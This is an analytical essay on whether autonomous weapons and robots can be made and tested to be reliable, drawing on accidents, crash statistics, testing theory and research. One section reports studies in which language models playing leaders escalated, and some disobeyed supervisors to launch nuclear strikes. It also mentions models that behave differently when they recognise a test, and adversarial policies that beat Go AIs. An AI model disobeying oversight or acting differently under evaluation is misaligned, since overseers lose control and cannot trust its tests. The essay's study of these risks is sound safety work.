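Delay is harder to notice because the data in a late message can be consistent and correct for the moment it was sent. A boat moving at 20 metres a second travels 4 metres in a fifth of a second, so if a position report arrives that late, the machine acts on a position that is wrong by 4 metres. Feng and colleagues cite experiments in which small delays in sensing, planning or control pushed a vehicle off course without triggering its fail-safes.

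Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 500 papers in *Safety in Embodied AI* and reached a compatible view. They argue that each ability a developer adds, from seeing to planning to using tools, brings new weaknesses and gives errors in the earlier stages another way to cause harm. Most of the work they reviewed concerns deliberate attacks, often in simulation or the laboratory. Both surveys are good evidence that errors can travel between layers, but neither gives a rate for working vehicles. Feng and colleagues state that the three detailed chains in their survey are illustrations.

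An accident in June 2025 shows the process outside a laboratory. Katrina Manson describes it in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Support vessels were towing US military drone boats out of a Californian harbour, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy software off. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent one drone a message that disabled the lock keeping the software off. The software had a rule to stay 80 metres from every other object. The tow rope presumably held the drone closer than that to the towboat, so the drone accelerated away, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat. It then turned and sped towards the towboat's captain in the water. A second captain steered his vessel between them, and a third crew pulled out the man, who escaped serious injury.

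The distance rule made sense for open water, and the accident could have happened with every sensor working. It resulted from a stray message, a remote lock and a rope, a combination the software's designers had apparently not considered. Reuters, citing a person with direct knowledge, attributes this accident and the July collision to software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software.

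The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "normal accidents". He argued that in a complex system with tightly connected parts, failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw, whatever safety devices the designers install. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies his theory to AI, and the harbour accident fits it well. But accidents can be inevitable and still rare. Airliners are also complex and tightly connected, yet decades of accident investigation have made crashes very rare. Those investigations relied on recovering the wreckage and sharing what was learned, and armies have more reason than airlines to keep their failures secret.

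### One flaw in a thousand drones

Drones that run the same software share its faults. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about 10 drones would fail. More than 20 would fail in fewer than two operations out of a thousand, and the chance that all 1,000 fail is 1 in 10 to the power of 2,000.

Now suppose the drones have no individual faults but share one flaw, which some condition, such as low sun on snow, triggers in 1 per cent of operations. The expected number of failures is still 10 per operation, but all 1,000 drones fail in that 1 per cent of operations and none fail in the rest.

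Real fleets fall between these cases. A standard formula gives the spread around the average, where n is the number of drones, p is the chance that any one of them fails, and ρ (rho) measures how closely the failures go together, from 0 for independent to 1 for all at once:

standard deviation = √( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

With the figures above, the standard deviation is about 3 drones when ρ is 0 and about 99 when ρ is 1. Even at a ρ of 0.1 it is about 32, ten times the figure for independent failures. Knowing the average failure rate therefore gives a planner very little idea of how many drones could fail on the worst day.

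A shared flaw is also easy to miss. If the army flies 50 operations and each has a 1 per cent chance of triggering the flaw, there is a 60 per cent chance that it never appears and the fleet's record stays perfect. If the drones' faults were independent, their failure rate would have been visible on the first day.

The closest real example is in Wuhan, where roughly a tenth of the Apollo Go fleet stopped at about the same time, based on Caixin Global's figure of over 1,000 cars in the city. If the faults had been independent, a hundred stoppages would have been practically impossible, even if each car had a 1 per cent chance of failing that evening. Baidu could send staff to the stranded cars, but an army could not do this for drones that fail over enemy territory. Instead of stopping, the drones may also carry out a thousand attacks on the wrong kind of object.

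Buying software from more than one company makes losing the whole fleet less likely. If half the drones run one program and half another, and each program has its own flaw with a 1 per cent chance of being triggered, the chance of losing every drone drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, provided that the same conditions do not trigger both flaws. The chance of losing at least half the fleet roughly doubles, to 2 per cent, and the average loss stays at 10 drones. The Navy's drone boats and the Air Force's YFQ-44A can both run software from more than one supplier, although companies that train on similar data may end up with similar flaws.

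### Fuel, factories and locks

Physical machines have limits that programs lack. A program can copy itself to thousands of computers in minutes if it has access to them, but a drone can't make another drone. It also needs fuel or a charged battery, can reach only what is within its range, and has to be reloaded by somebody once it has dropped its only bomb. Reuters reported in 2025 that BlackSea, which makes the drone boats from the harbour accident, was building dozens of them a month, and that American autonomous speedboats could cost as much as a few million dollars each. Production rates and prices like these limit the damage that one faulty program can do. The limit is rising where drones are cheap, as Ukraine's use of more than 10,000 Hornets in three months suggests, but a program still can't use more drones than have been built.

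Designers can also add *interlocks*, devices that physically prevent an action unless some condition is met. After the harbour accident, engineers fitted the boats with a physical button to block accidental commands of that kind, according to Isegoria. Weapon fuzes have long used a similar device, a mechanical barrier that separates the detonator from the main charge and moves aside only after the fuze has sensed signs of a real launch, such as strong acceleration. Because the barrier is physical, a model's output cannot bypass it, and errors in the model's parameters do not weaken it.

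Interlocks can partly compensate for a lost radio link. A timer could disarm a warhead 20 minutes after launch without any signal, and some land mines already become inert when their battery runs down. However, an interlock's independence depends on how it is wired. The boats' safety lock failed in June 2025 because somebody could open it remotely. Feng and colleagues likewise argue that emergency stops on industrial robots should not rely on commands from the ordinary control program.

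An interlock can only enforce limits on measurable quantities, such as speed, time or distance from the launch site. It cannot distinguish an ambulance from a troop carrier. A map boundary is less dependable than these limits because it relies on the drone's position data, which jamming can corrupt. Another approach, *runtime assurance*, pairs the complex controller with a simple monitor that switches to a backup when a command would break a set limit. This can prevent a collision or a stall, but it offers little help with choosing a target because nobody has a simple rule for recognising a lawful one.

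### What RAND proposes

The fullest set of design proposals is in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), from the American research organisation RAND. They consider what could happen if artificial general intelligence (AI able to perform any intellectual task that a person can) arrives when millions of capable robots are already in use. They worry most about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run such a model. A single update or hack could put these robots to work for an enemy. In one scenario, hijacked drones and vehicles carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while driverless cars block the fire crews' routes.

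This is a discussion paper built on scenarios, with no experiments, and the authors note that experts disagree about when such AI might arrive. Their remedies do not depend on a date. They want safe design first, then rules on physical and digital security, and then laws, including bans on the riskiest combinations. Specific options include:

- using only narrow AI in the controllers that drive and fly robots
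- limiting speed, range of motion and force to what the job needs
- installing updates only over a wire, while the robot is at rest
- giving authorised people an encrypted link for taking control
- ranking the ways to shut down: avoid people first, then critical infrastructure, then go to a safe place and wait for repair

Much of this is based on *least functionality*, a principle from computer security. A robot should have only the abilities its task requires, which limits the damage a hijacker or a fault can cause. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

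Vermeer and colleagues exclude robots that an enemy state builds for war, and they would ban armed robots with general intelligence for civilians while leaving room for military use. Some of their proposals suit weapons better than others. The narrow controllers they propose are already normal in small drones. Updating drones only by wire would protect a fleet from hijacking in flight, but it would also leave a known fault in place until the drones return. A beacon that announces each robot's position and status would get a combat drone shot down. A receiver for shutdown signals is a sound precaution in a warehouse, but in a military fleet, an enemy who obtained the code could ground every drone. A damaged aircraft can follow their ranking of shutdown modes only if it can still steer and detect where people are.

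The principle of least functionality conflicts with a military need. Vermeer and colleagues count a small onboard computer as a protection because it cannot run a large model. But armies facing jamming want more computing on board so that their drones can work without a link.

### Differences of kind and of degree

Most of these differences are matters of degree. Software can also do irreversible harm, such as when medical records leak or a commander kills people by acting on a bad computer-generated target list. Phones also run shrunken models, and fraud detectors work from partial and misleading data. Anyone can download a model with open weights and study it without capturing a vehicle or weapon. Flaws shared across platforms come from the software they run.

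An aircraft in flight can't simply stop the way a program can, so its designer must choose among hazards. And when a drone loses its link, nobody can intervene. A developer also can't monitor an AI model on an isolated computer, but a person in the room can unplug it.

The Harpy already had both of these, so they are not new with AI, but it attacks only radars. Neural networks let an army send a machine it cannot stop or recall to look for trucks and buildings, which civilians also use.

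## How reliable must an autonomous weapon be, and can tests show it?

If nobody can correct a weapon after launch, its makers have to find its faults beforehand. A high accuracy figure is weak evidence that they have, unless the number of civilians in the area is also known. Showing that a weapon rarely makes a serious mistake takes a very large number of trials.

### A classifier that is 98 per cent accurate and usually wrong

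Imagine an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. A *classifier*, the part of the software that sorts objects in the camera image into categories, finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. On average it flags 9.5 military vehicles and 19.8 civilian ones (2 per cent of 990), so only about a third of its choices are right:

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 19.8) ≈ 0.32

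The classifier labelled 98 per cent of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise that figure. But a program that labelled every vehicle civilian would score 99 per cent, because 990 of them are civilian. A drone with one warhead that attacked the first vehicle the classifier flagged would hit a civilian vehicle about two times in three.

Civilian vehicles are so common in this area that a false-alarm rate of just 2 per cent produces more false targets than real ones. If engineers cut the rate to 0.2 per cent, the classifier flags only about two civilian vehicles, and about 83 per cent of the vehicles it flags are real targets. For 99 per cent to be real targets, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

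The error rate depends as much on the mix of vehicles as on the software. On a road near the front where half the vehicles are military, the original classifier would be right about 98 per cent of the time. A commander can therefore prevent many errors by choosing where to use the weapon, without changing the network. This also supports the old practice of using autonomous weapons only against radars, missiles and warships, which have few civilian lookalikes.

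Engineers can also trade one kind of error for another by changing the recognition score an object must exceed before the weapon attacks it. A higher threshold spares more civilian vehicles but lets more military ones escape, and an army that loses the drone whether or not it attacks has a reason to set the threshold low. The score is an unreliable estimate of the probability that a vehicle is military. If half the training pictures showed military trucks but most vehicles on the road are civilian, far fewer than 87 per cent of the vehicles that score 0.87 will be military.

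Recognition errors are only one way a weapon can kill the wrong people. The drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people after it missed its target. A useful test must therefore count wrongful attacks from every cause, including bad steering and faulty fuzes.

### Thirty thousand engagements

Suppose a weapon has a probability p of making a wrongful attack in each engagement. If the engagements are independent, the probability of n in a row without a wrongful attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers then ask how large p could be and still leave a reasonable chance of such a clean record. They usually draw the line at 5 per cent:

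(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n trials without a failure, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

To show that a weapon makes fewer than one wrongful attack in 10,000 engagements, testers need about 30,000 representative engagements with no wrongful attacks. At ten a day, that takes more than eight years. If one wrongful attack occurs, they need about 47,000 engagements in total. Ukraine's test of guidance modules gave each manufacturer three attempts. Three hits out of three would have shown only that the failure rate was below 63 per cent (calculated with the exact formula, because the rule of three is too rough for so few attempts).

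The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers fly 100 engagements a day for 300 days. If all the engagements on a given day succeed or fail together, because the light and the targets are the same, the 30,000 engagements count as only 300 trials, and the testers can claim only a failure rate below 1 in 100.

Engineers normally avoid such large tests by combining parts that they can test separately. If a fuze has two safety barriers that each fail once in 100 times, and nothing makes both fail together, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. About 300 trials of each barrier without a failure would be enough to support that figure. This method works poorly for recognition, because if one network misidentifies a truck, another that learned from similar pictures probably will too.

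No treaty sets a maximum rate of wrongful attacks, and how low the rate must be depends on how often an army uses the weapon. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. At that volume, a rate of one wrongful attack in 10,000 would mean about one in three months, and a rate of one in 100 would mean about 100.

### How test results go out of date

Test results apply to the software, surroundings and enemy tactics used in the tests, and may not hold for others. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and tested and those in which it is used. Three ordinary events in a war cause distribution shift or otherwise make earlier test results weaker evidence of reliability.

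The developer may update the model after testing. Retraining a network on photographs of a new enemy truck can change parameters throughout it, so the update may fix one error and cause another on images the old version handled well. The 30,000 engagements are direct evidence only about the old version. Testers can run recorded images through the new one, which takes little effort and catches many new errors, but they can't use a recording to see where the drone would have flown after a different choice. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing, but an eight-year programme is too slow for software that changes every few months.

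When an army moves the weapon to a new theatre, the terrain, weather and civilian vehicles change. Militias may drive most of the pickup trucks in one country, while farmers drive most of them in another. A weapon that treats pickups as targets will then be wrong much more often in the second country, even if its classifier recognises pickups perfectly.

The enemy also adapts. A failure rate is an average over many situations, and an opponent looks for the worst one. A pattern of netting that confuses the network may appear by chance in one test out of thousands, but an enemy who discovers it will put it on every truck. Often this only makes the weapon miss. The danger to civilians is greater when soldiers disguise launchers as ordinary civilian trucks and the side using the weapon retrains the network to flag trucks of that shape.

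Old test results keep some value after these changes. A weapon that did well in two climates is more likely to work in a third than an untested one. But testers can no longer state a failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, because their earlier trials do not represent the new conditions.

### Crashes of self-driving cars

Armies publish little about how their weapons fail, so the best public record of AI-driven machines comes from civilian roads. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, draws on it in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (February 2026). She sorts Californian crashes from 2023 into four types:

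| Type | Share of crashes | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there, and the driver behind hits it |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | Another road user does something the software did not predict |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or gate, or drives into floodwater |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car detects a cyclist but chooses a path the cyclist cannot avoid |

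According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the last two types, which make up 17 per cent of the crashes, and discovered the others after putting the cars on the road. Her main example of an unexpected action is a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her. It then failed to detect her underneath and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Most human drivers would have known where she was, but the car had no sensor pointing under itself, and its software kept no record that she had been in front of it a moment earlier.

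The table gives shares of crashes, not how often the cars crash. The largest category is also partly an inference. Cummings counts rear-end collisions as "possible" false detections, but some drivers follow too closely, and rear-end collisions also make up about 30 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

Newer figures suggest that driverless cars may have fewer rear-end collisions than human drivers, even if these make up a larger share of their crashes. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger compared cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, with human drivers. They did so for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind people report to the police, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*.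 If half of Waymo's crashes were rear-end collisions like those in Cummings's table, there would be about 0.64 of them per million miles, about half the human rate of roughly 1.2 for such collisions.

The study is a preprint and covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports a crash rate 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent below it in San Francisco and 4 per cent above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo has since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

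Some objections to these comparisons are reasonable. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to city streets the company has mapped in advance. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) relays the complaint that new cars with expensive sensors are compared with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. It also quotes Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks such totals can make rare cases and minor incidents look less important than they are. None of these objections seems enough to explain the whole gap in injuries.

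Deaths, the outcome people care about most, are harder to measure because they are rare. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Few machines have as long a safety record as Waymo's cars. Even so, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to separate fatal crashes from its other statistics, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

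Cummings rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, on the grounds that every self-driving company has staff who help its cars remotely. The crash figures measure the car and its helpers together, so this objection weakens the case for applying them to weapons, though it does not refute the figures themselves. A robotaxi can stop and get remote help when its software is uncertain, but a jammed drone cannot contact anyone and often cannot stop.

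### Why simulation is not enough

A simulator can run 30,000 engagements overnight, but applying the rule of three to those runs puts an upper limit on the failure rate of the simulated weapon in the simulated world. That limit applies to the real weapon only as far as the simulator reproduces whatever makes the real weapon fail.

Cummings argues that developers who rely on simulation alone may never discover *latent failures*, faults that stay hidden until particular conditions arise. People who build a simulator include the hazards they can think of, so they would not simulate a pedestrian under a car unless they had imagined that happening. Experience with the racing drone Swift supports her argument. Even for a fixed indoor course, its developers had to record real flights to correct the simulator.

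She wants governments to pay for physical test ranges where engineers can try AI weapons against real objects in real weather. Because the ranges would be expensive, she suggests that countries share them with one another and with companies. She also suggests that the United Nations, NATO and interested states agree on detailed test procedures. Sharing the ranges would also spread the lessons learned, as accident reports do in aviation. She says self-driving companies currently keep such lessons to themselves.

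Testing on a range also has limits, because testers cannot put real families there or an enemy who is trying to win, and they will never fly 30,000 engagements. A range is probably best used to reveal kinds of failure nobody had thought of and to check the simulator, which can then run the large number of engagements needed. Self-driving companies found their hidden faults by operating among the public for years. The military equivalent is to use the weapon in a war, as Russia appears to be doing.

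Her case against language models in weapons is less up to date because it relies partly on tests of GPT-4 and older models, including a 53 per cent score on spatial reasoning from a 2023 study. Newer models are much more capable, so these results are poor evidence of what a developer could build today. The argument for physical testing does not depend on these results.

### Checking what a model will decide

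Testers can count the errors of a drone's classifier because it has few possible outputs, but they can't do the same for a large language model that advises a headquarters, since it can propose almost anything. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States argue that no current method can verify whether an advanced model in military use will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

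Nuclear arms control relied on physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Each side could check the instrument and trust the reading. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that a model's code and parameters give no comparable outward sign of what it will do. Researchers are trying to work out from the parameters how models reach their outputs, but their methods do not yet produce conclusions that experts generally accept.

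Fujimoto and Benz cite two sets of simulated crises, in which language models played national leaders, as evidence of danger. In the first, all five models tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In the second, which tested 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not prevent this. Both were role-playing exercises, and even the newer models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but not how often a current model would behave this way in a real headquarters. They also have little bearing on a drone that looks for trucks.

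The broader argument is stronger, because a language model could face more situations than anyone can test, and some models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. Anthropic gives a related reason for refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, saying that today's frontier models are too unreliable for them.

An army can also check its own model more easily than a rival's, because it can run its own software as often as it likes, while an inspector has to get access first. Fujimoto and Benz propose that states agree which parameters, code, training data and logs they will share, and that they monitor the computing power used for military AI. They suspect that more computing power means more risk in military systems, and they call for research to test this. Even if they are right about large models, a limit on computing power would probably not cover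 the kind of drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, which runs on a small, cheap computer.

### The argument over safety thresholds

Safety engineers usually set a tolerable level of risk, then gather evidence that a machine stays below it. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies have replaced this practice with a weaker one that uses the same terms. They cite *safety integrity levels* as an example of established thresholds. Each level sets a maximum chance that a protective function will fail when needed. The last column below lists how many failure-free trials are needed, by the rule of three, to demonstrate that a function meets each level's upper limit.

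| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Trials without failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

In a factory, the protective function might be a valve that shuts off gas. The nearest equivalent in an autonomous weapon is whatever makes it hold fire when the object in view is not a lawful target.

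Khlaaf and Myers West object in particular to the new use of the term *safety case*. Traditionally, a safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for one stated use in one stated environment. AI developers have applied the term to claims like a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or saying how unlikely it must be. The two authors criticize general benchmarks for a similar reason. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and would not accept a good score on a general test instead.

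The criticism is sound when a company or an army offers a general evaluation as evidence that a weapon is safe. It is too harsh on the companies' frameworks, which developers wrote to catch dangerous abilities in general-purpose models, for which nobody has meaningful failure rates. The traditional method doesn't solve the practical problem either, because a developer who adopted SIL 4 for target recognition would still need 30,000 trials or some other convincing evidence.

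Khlaaf and Myers West would probably reply that a system that cannot meet the threshold should stay out of service. In a separate post, their AI Now Institute argues for a moratorium on military uses of AI until there is rigorous evidence that they are safe, and complains that the public cannot see evaluations of systems already in use. Khlaaf and Myers West also think that engineers should calculate risks while elected representatives and regulators decide which ones society accepts. That division of work is harder to maintain when both the weapon and its test results are secret.

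### Test accidents and a smaller test office

A successful demonstration can be poor evidence that a system is reliable, as the US Navy's drone boats showed. In April 2025 the Navy unit that buys the boats publicised a successful demonstration of their control software. By the end of July, one boat had capsized the vessel towing it and another had run into a stalled boat. Reuters reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

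The Pentagon described its approach as "competitive and iterative". But the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to the maker of the boats in the harbour accident, so it was buying them in quantity while tests were still revealing basic faults. The two accidents aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because the Navy has not published how many hours the boats ran without trouble.

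The Pentagon also has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), that oversees the services' own tests. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the American watchdog group POGO, explains that operational testing checks whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not only whether it meets its technical specifications. For an autonomous weapon, such tests would include jamming, bad weather and enemy decoys.

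Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office in May 2025. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By September 2025 staffing had recovered to 45.

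*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concludes that the cuts left the testing office less able to oversee tests of the 173 weapon programmes on its list. The list had held 265 programmes a year earlier, though some left it for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had too many programmes, some in fields they did not know. Military Times adds that electronic warfare was one of the gaps, which matters because jamming is a main reason for giving weapons autonomy. GAO found a higher risk that faulty weapons will reach troops, but did not identify any that had.

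Outsiders can now check less of this. On 30 July 2026 the office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon restricts access to weapons testing reports* (2026). The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from details in the reports. This is a plausible worry about future reports but a weaker reason for hiding old ones, which any interested government has had years to copy. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish the reports.

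### Compared with soldiers and existing weapons

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that it is unfair to demand no more than one error in 10,000, because nobody demands that of people. Soldiers shoot at the wrong vehicles when they are tired or afraid. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship in Kunduz, Afghanistan, mistook a hospital for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. Artillery shells cannot recognise anything, so if an army would otherwise shell a road, a drone that picks out trucks and is sometimes wrong may kill fewer civilians.

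People make the same argument about driving. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from the association of American state road-safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to require more than a matching average, but the comparison still matters, because if a machine really did kill fewer civilians than the alternative, more civilians would die if it were not used.

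A matching error rate would still leave two problems. Machines with the same flaw can all fail on the same day, as the robotaxis in Wuhan did. A cheap weapon may also lead an army to attack more often, and ten times as many attacks at the same error rate would include ten times as many wrongful ones.

People can also use knowledge that the sensors don't supply. Fujimoto and Benz recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 received a warning of five American nuclear missiles and judged it a false alarm. Satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. This is an extreme case of the base-rate problem, because real launches are so rare that almost any such alarm will be false. But Petrov's decision and Kunduz are single cases, so they don't establish how reliable officers or gunship crews are in general.

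A fair comparison would need records that armies do not publish, for people and machines alike:

- how many attacks each made, and how many vehicles or people each examined and left alone
- independent findings on whom each attack killed or injured
- the terrain, weather, jamming and number of civilians nearby
- a definition of a wrongful attack that both sides of the comparison share
- the software version in each machine, so that analysts can spot one flaw behind many errors

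Road-safety researchers have had trouble with a much easier version of this task. Most robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage, and without it nobody can calculate a crash rate, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The IIHS researchers judged only 22 per cent of 736 reported crashes comparable with those that people report to the police. Human crash records are also incomplete. The institute estimates that about half of all human crashes never reach the police, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026), also from ConsumerAffairs.

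Comparing the error rates of soldiers and machines requires many attacks, even with good records. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong vehicle once in 100 attacks and a machine does so once in 200. Analysts would need about 4,700 investigated attacks by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Even for the Zaporizhzhia strike, investigators had to infer what the drone was aiming at.

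## Does superhuman skill make an autonomous weapon safer?

The claim that more capable weapons would spare civilians rests mostly on argument, because there are no records that compare soldiers and machines. The best-known version comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though never perfectly. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, a philosophical essay, calls this by far the most compelling case for moral gains from autonomous weapons. The US government makes a similar claim about civilian harm.

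### Arkin's case for the machine

Arkin starts from evidence of how soldiers behave, citing a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants, by needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all of them as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat people. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the law under the stress of war, even with training.

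These figures cover attitudes and misconduct that troops admitted to, and they don't show how many lives a calmer fighter would save. Many civilian deaths also have little to do with anger, such as those in Kunduz, where a gunship crew attacked the wrong building.

Arkin gives six reasons why a robot could do better, and greater capability supplies only some of them.

| Arkin's reason | What would supply it |
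|---|---|
| It need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure | Its settings, and a commander willing to lose it |
| Its sensors can be better than human eyes and ears | Better hardware and more capable recognition software |
| It has no fear, anger or frustration | Any machine, however simple |
| It need not ignore facts that contradict its expectations | Uncertain, since software has fixed errors of its own |
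| It can combine data from many sources faster | More capable software |
| It can watch the soldiers beside it and report violations | More capable software, and an army that wants the reports |

Finer perception is the strongest reason to think superhuman skill makes an autonomous weapon safer. Where most vehicles are civilian, even a slightly lower false-alarm rate spares many of them, and a drone can go closer for a second look than a soldier would dare to. Flying skill also helps. A better pilot, human or not, would have avoided hitting the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia, although blowing up propane tanks in a city is also dangerous.

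Whether a drone holds fire when in doubt depends on its firing threshold, which an army can set low on a very capable drone and high on a crude one.

Two accidents show why the fourth reason is uncertain. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's computer showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Arkin cites this case, and it supports his argument because software would have read the altitude correctly. In 2003 the computer of an American Patriot battery wrongly classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

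Arkin is more cautious than many who cite him. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he says robots could outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, but "not soon and not easily". His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. He thinks an outright ban is premature but supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. He adds that armies might have a moral duty to use robots if the robots proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians.

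Some critics object that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself, however skilled the machine is. The philosopher Robert Sparrow examines this objection in *Robots and Respect* (2016) and concludes that its foundations are weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

Even by Arkin's own criteria, besides being skilled, the weapon has to withstand an enemy's attempts to deceive it, judge situations with no clear right answer, and stay within its orders.

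### The Go programs that lost to bad players

*Worst-case robustness* is how well a system performs on the most damaging inputs an opponent can find. It can be poor even when average performance is superhuman, as researchers showed with the board game Go.

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training used less than 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's.

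The attacker loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo misjudges how vulnerable the ring is. More search helped only partly, and KataGo still lost 72 per cent of the games when it examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs.

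*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to patch this weakness.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence, adding positions from the attack to the training games. The retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker. But a newly trained attacker won 65 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 27 per cent when it examined 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plain-language summary. After the developers added this attack to the training too, Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which won 56 per cent of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

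The researchers also trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained against, but a new attacker with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation beat it in 81 per cent of games at a lower search setting. The ring attack still worked when they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how to handle a ring.

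A Go program ought to be easier to defend than an autonomous weapon, because the whole board is visible, each player has a limited set of legal moves, and nothing like fog or glare interferes. A drone's camera faces far more variety. Later attackers won less often when KataGo searched more deeply, so the defences did help, but a small drone has little computing power to spare for extra checking.

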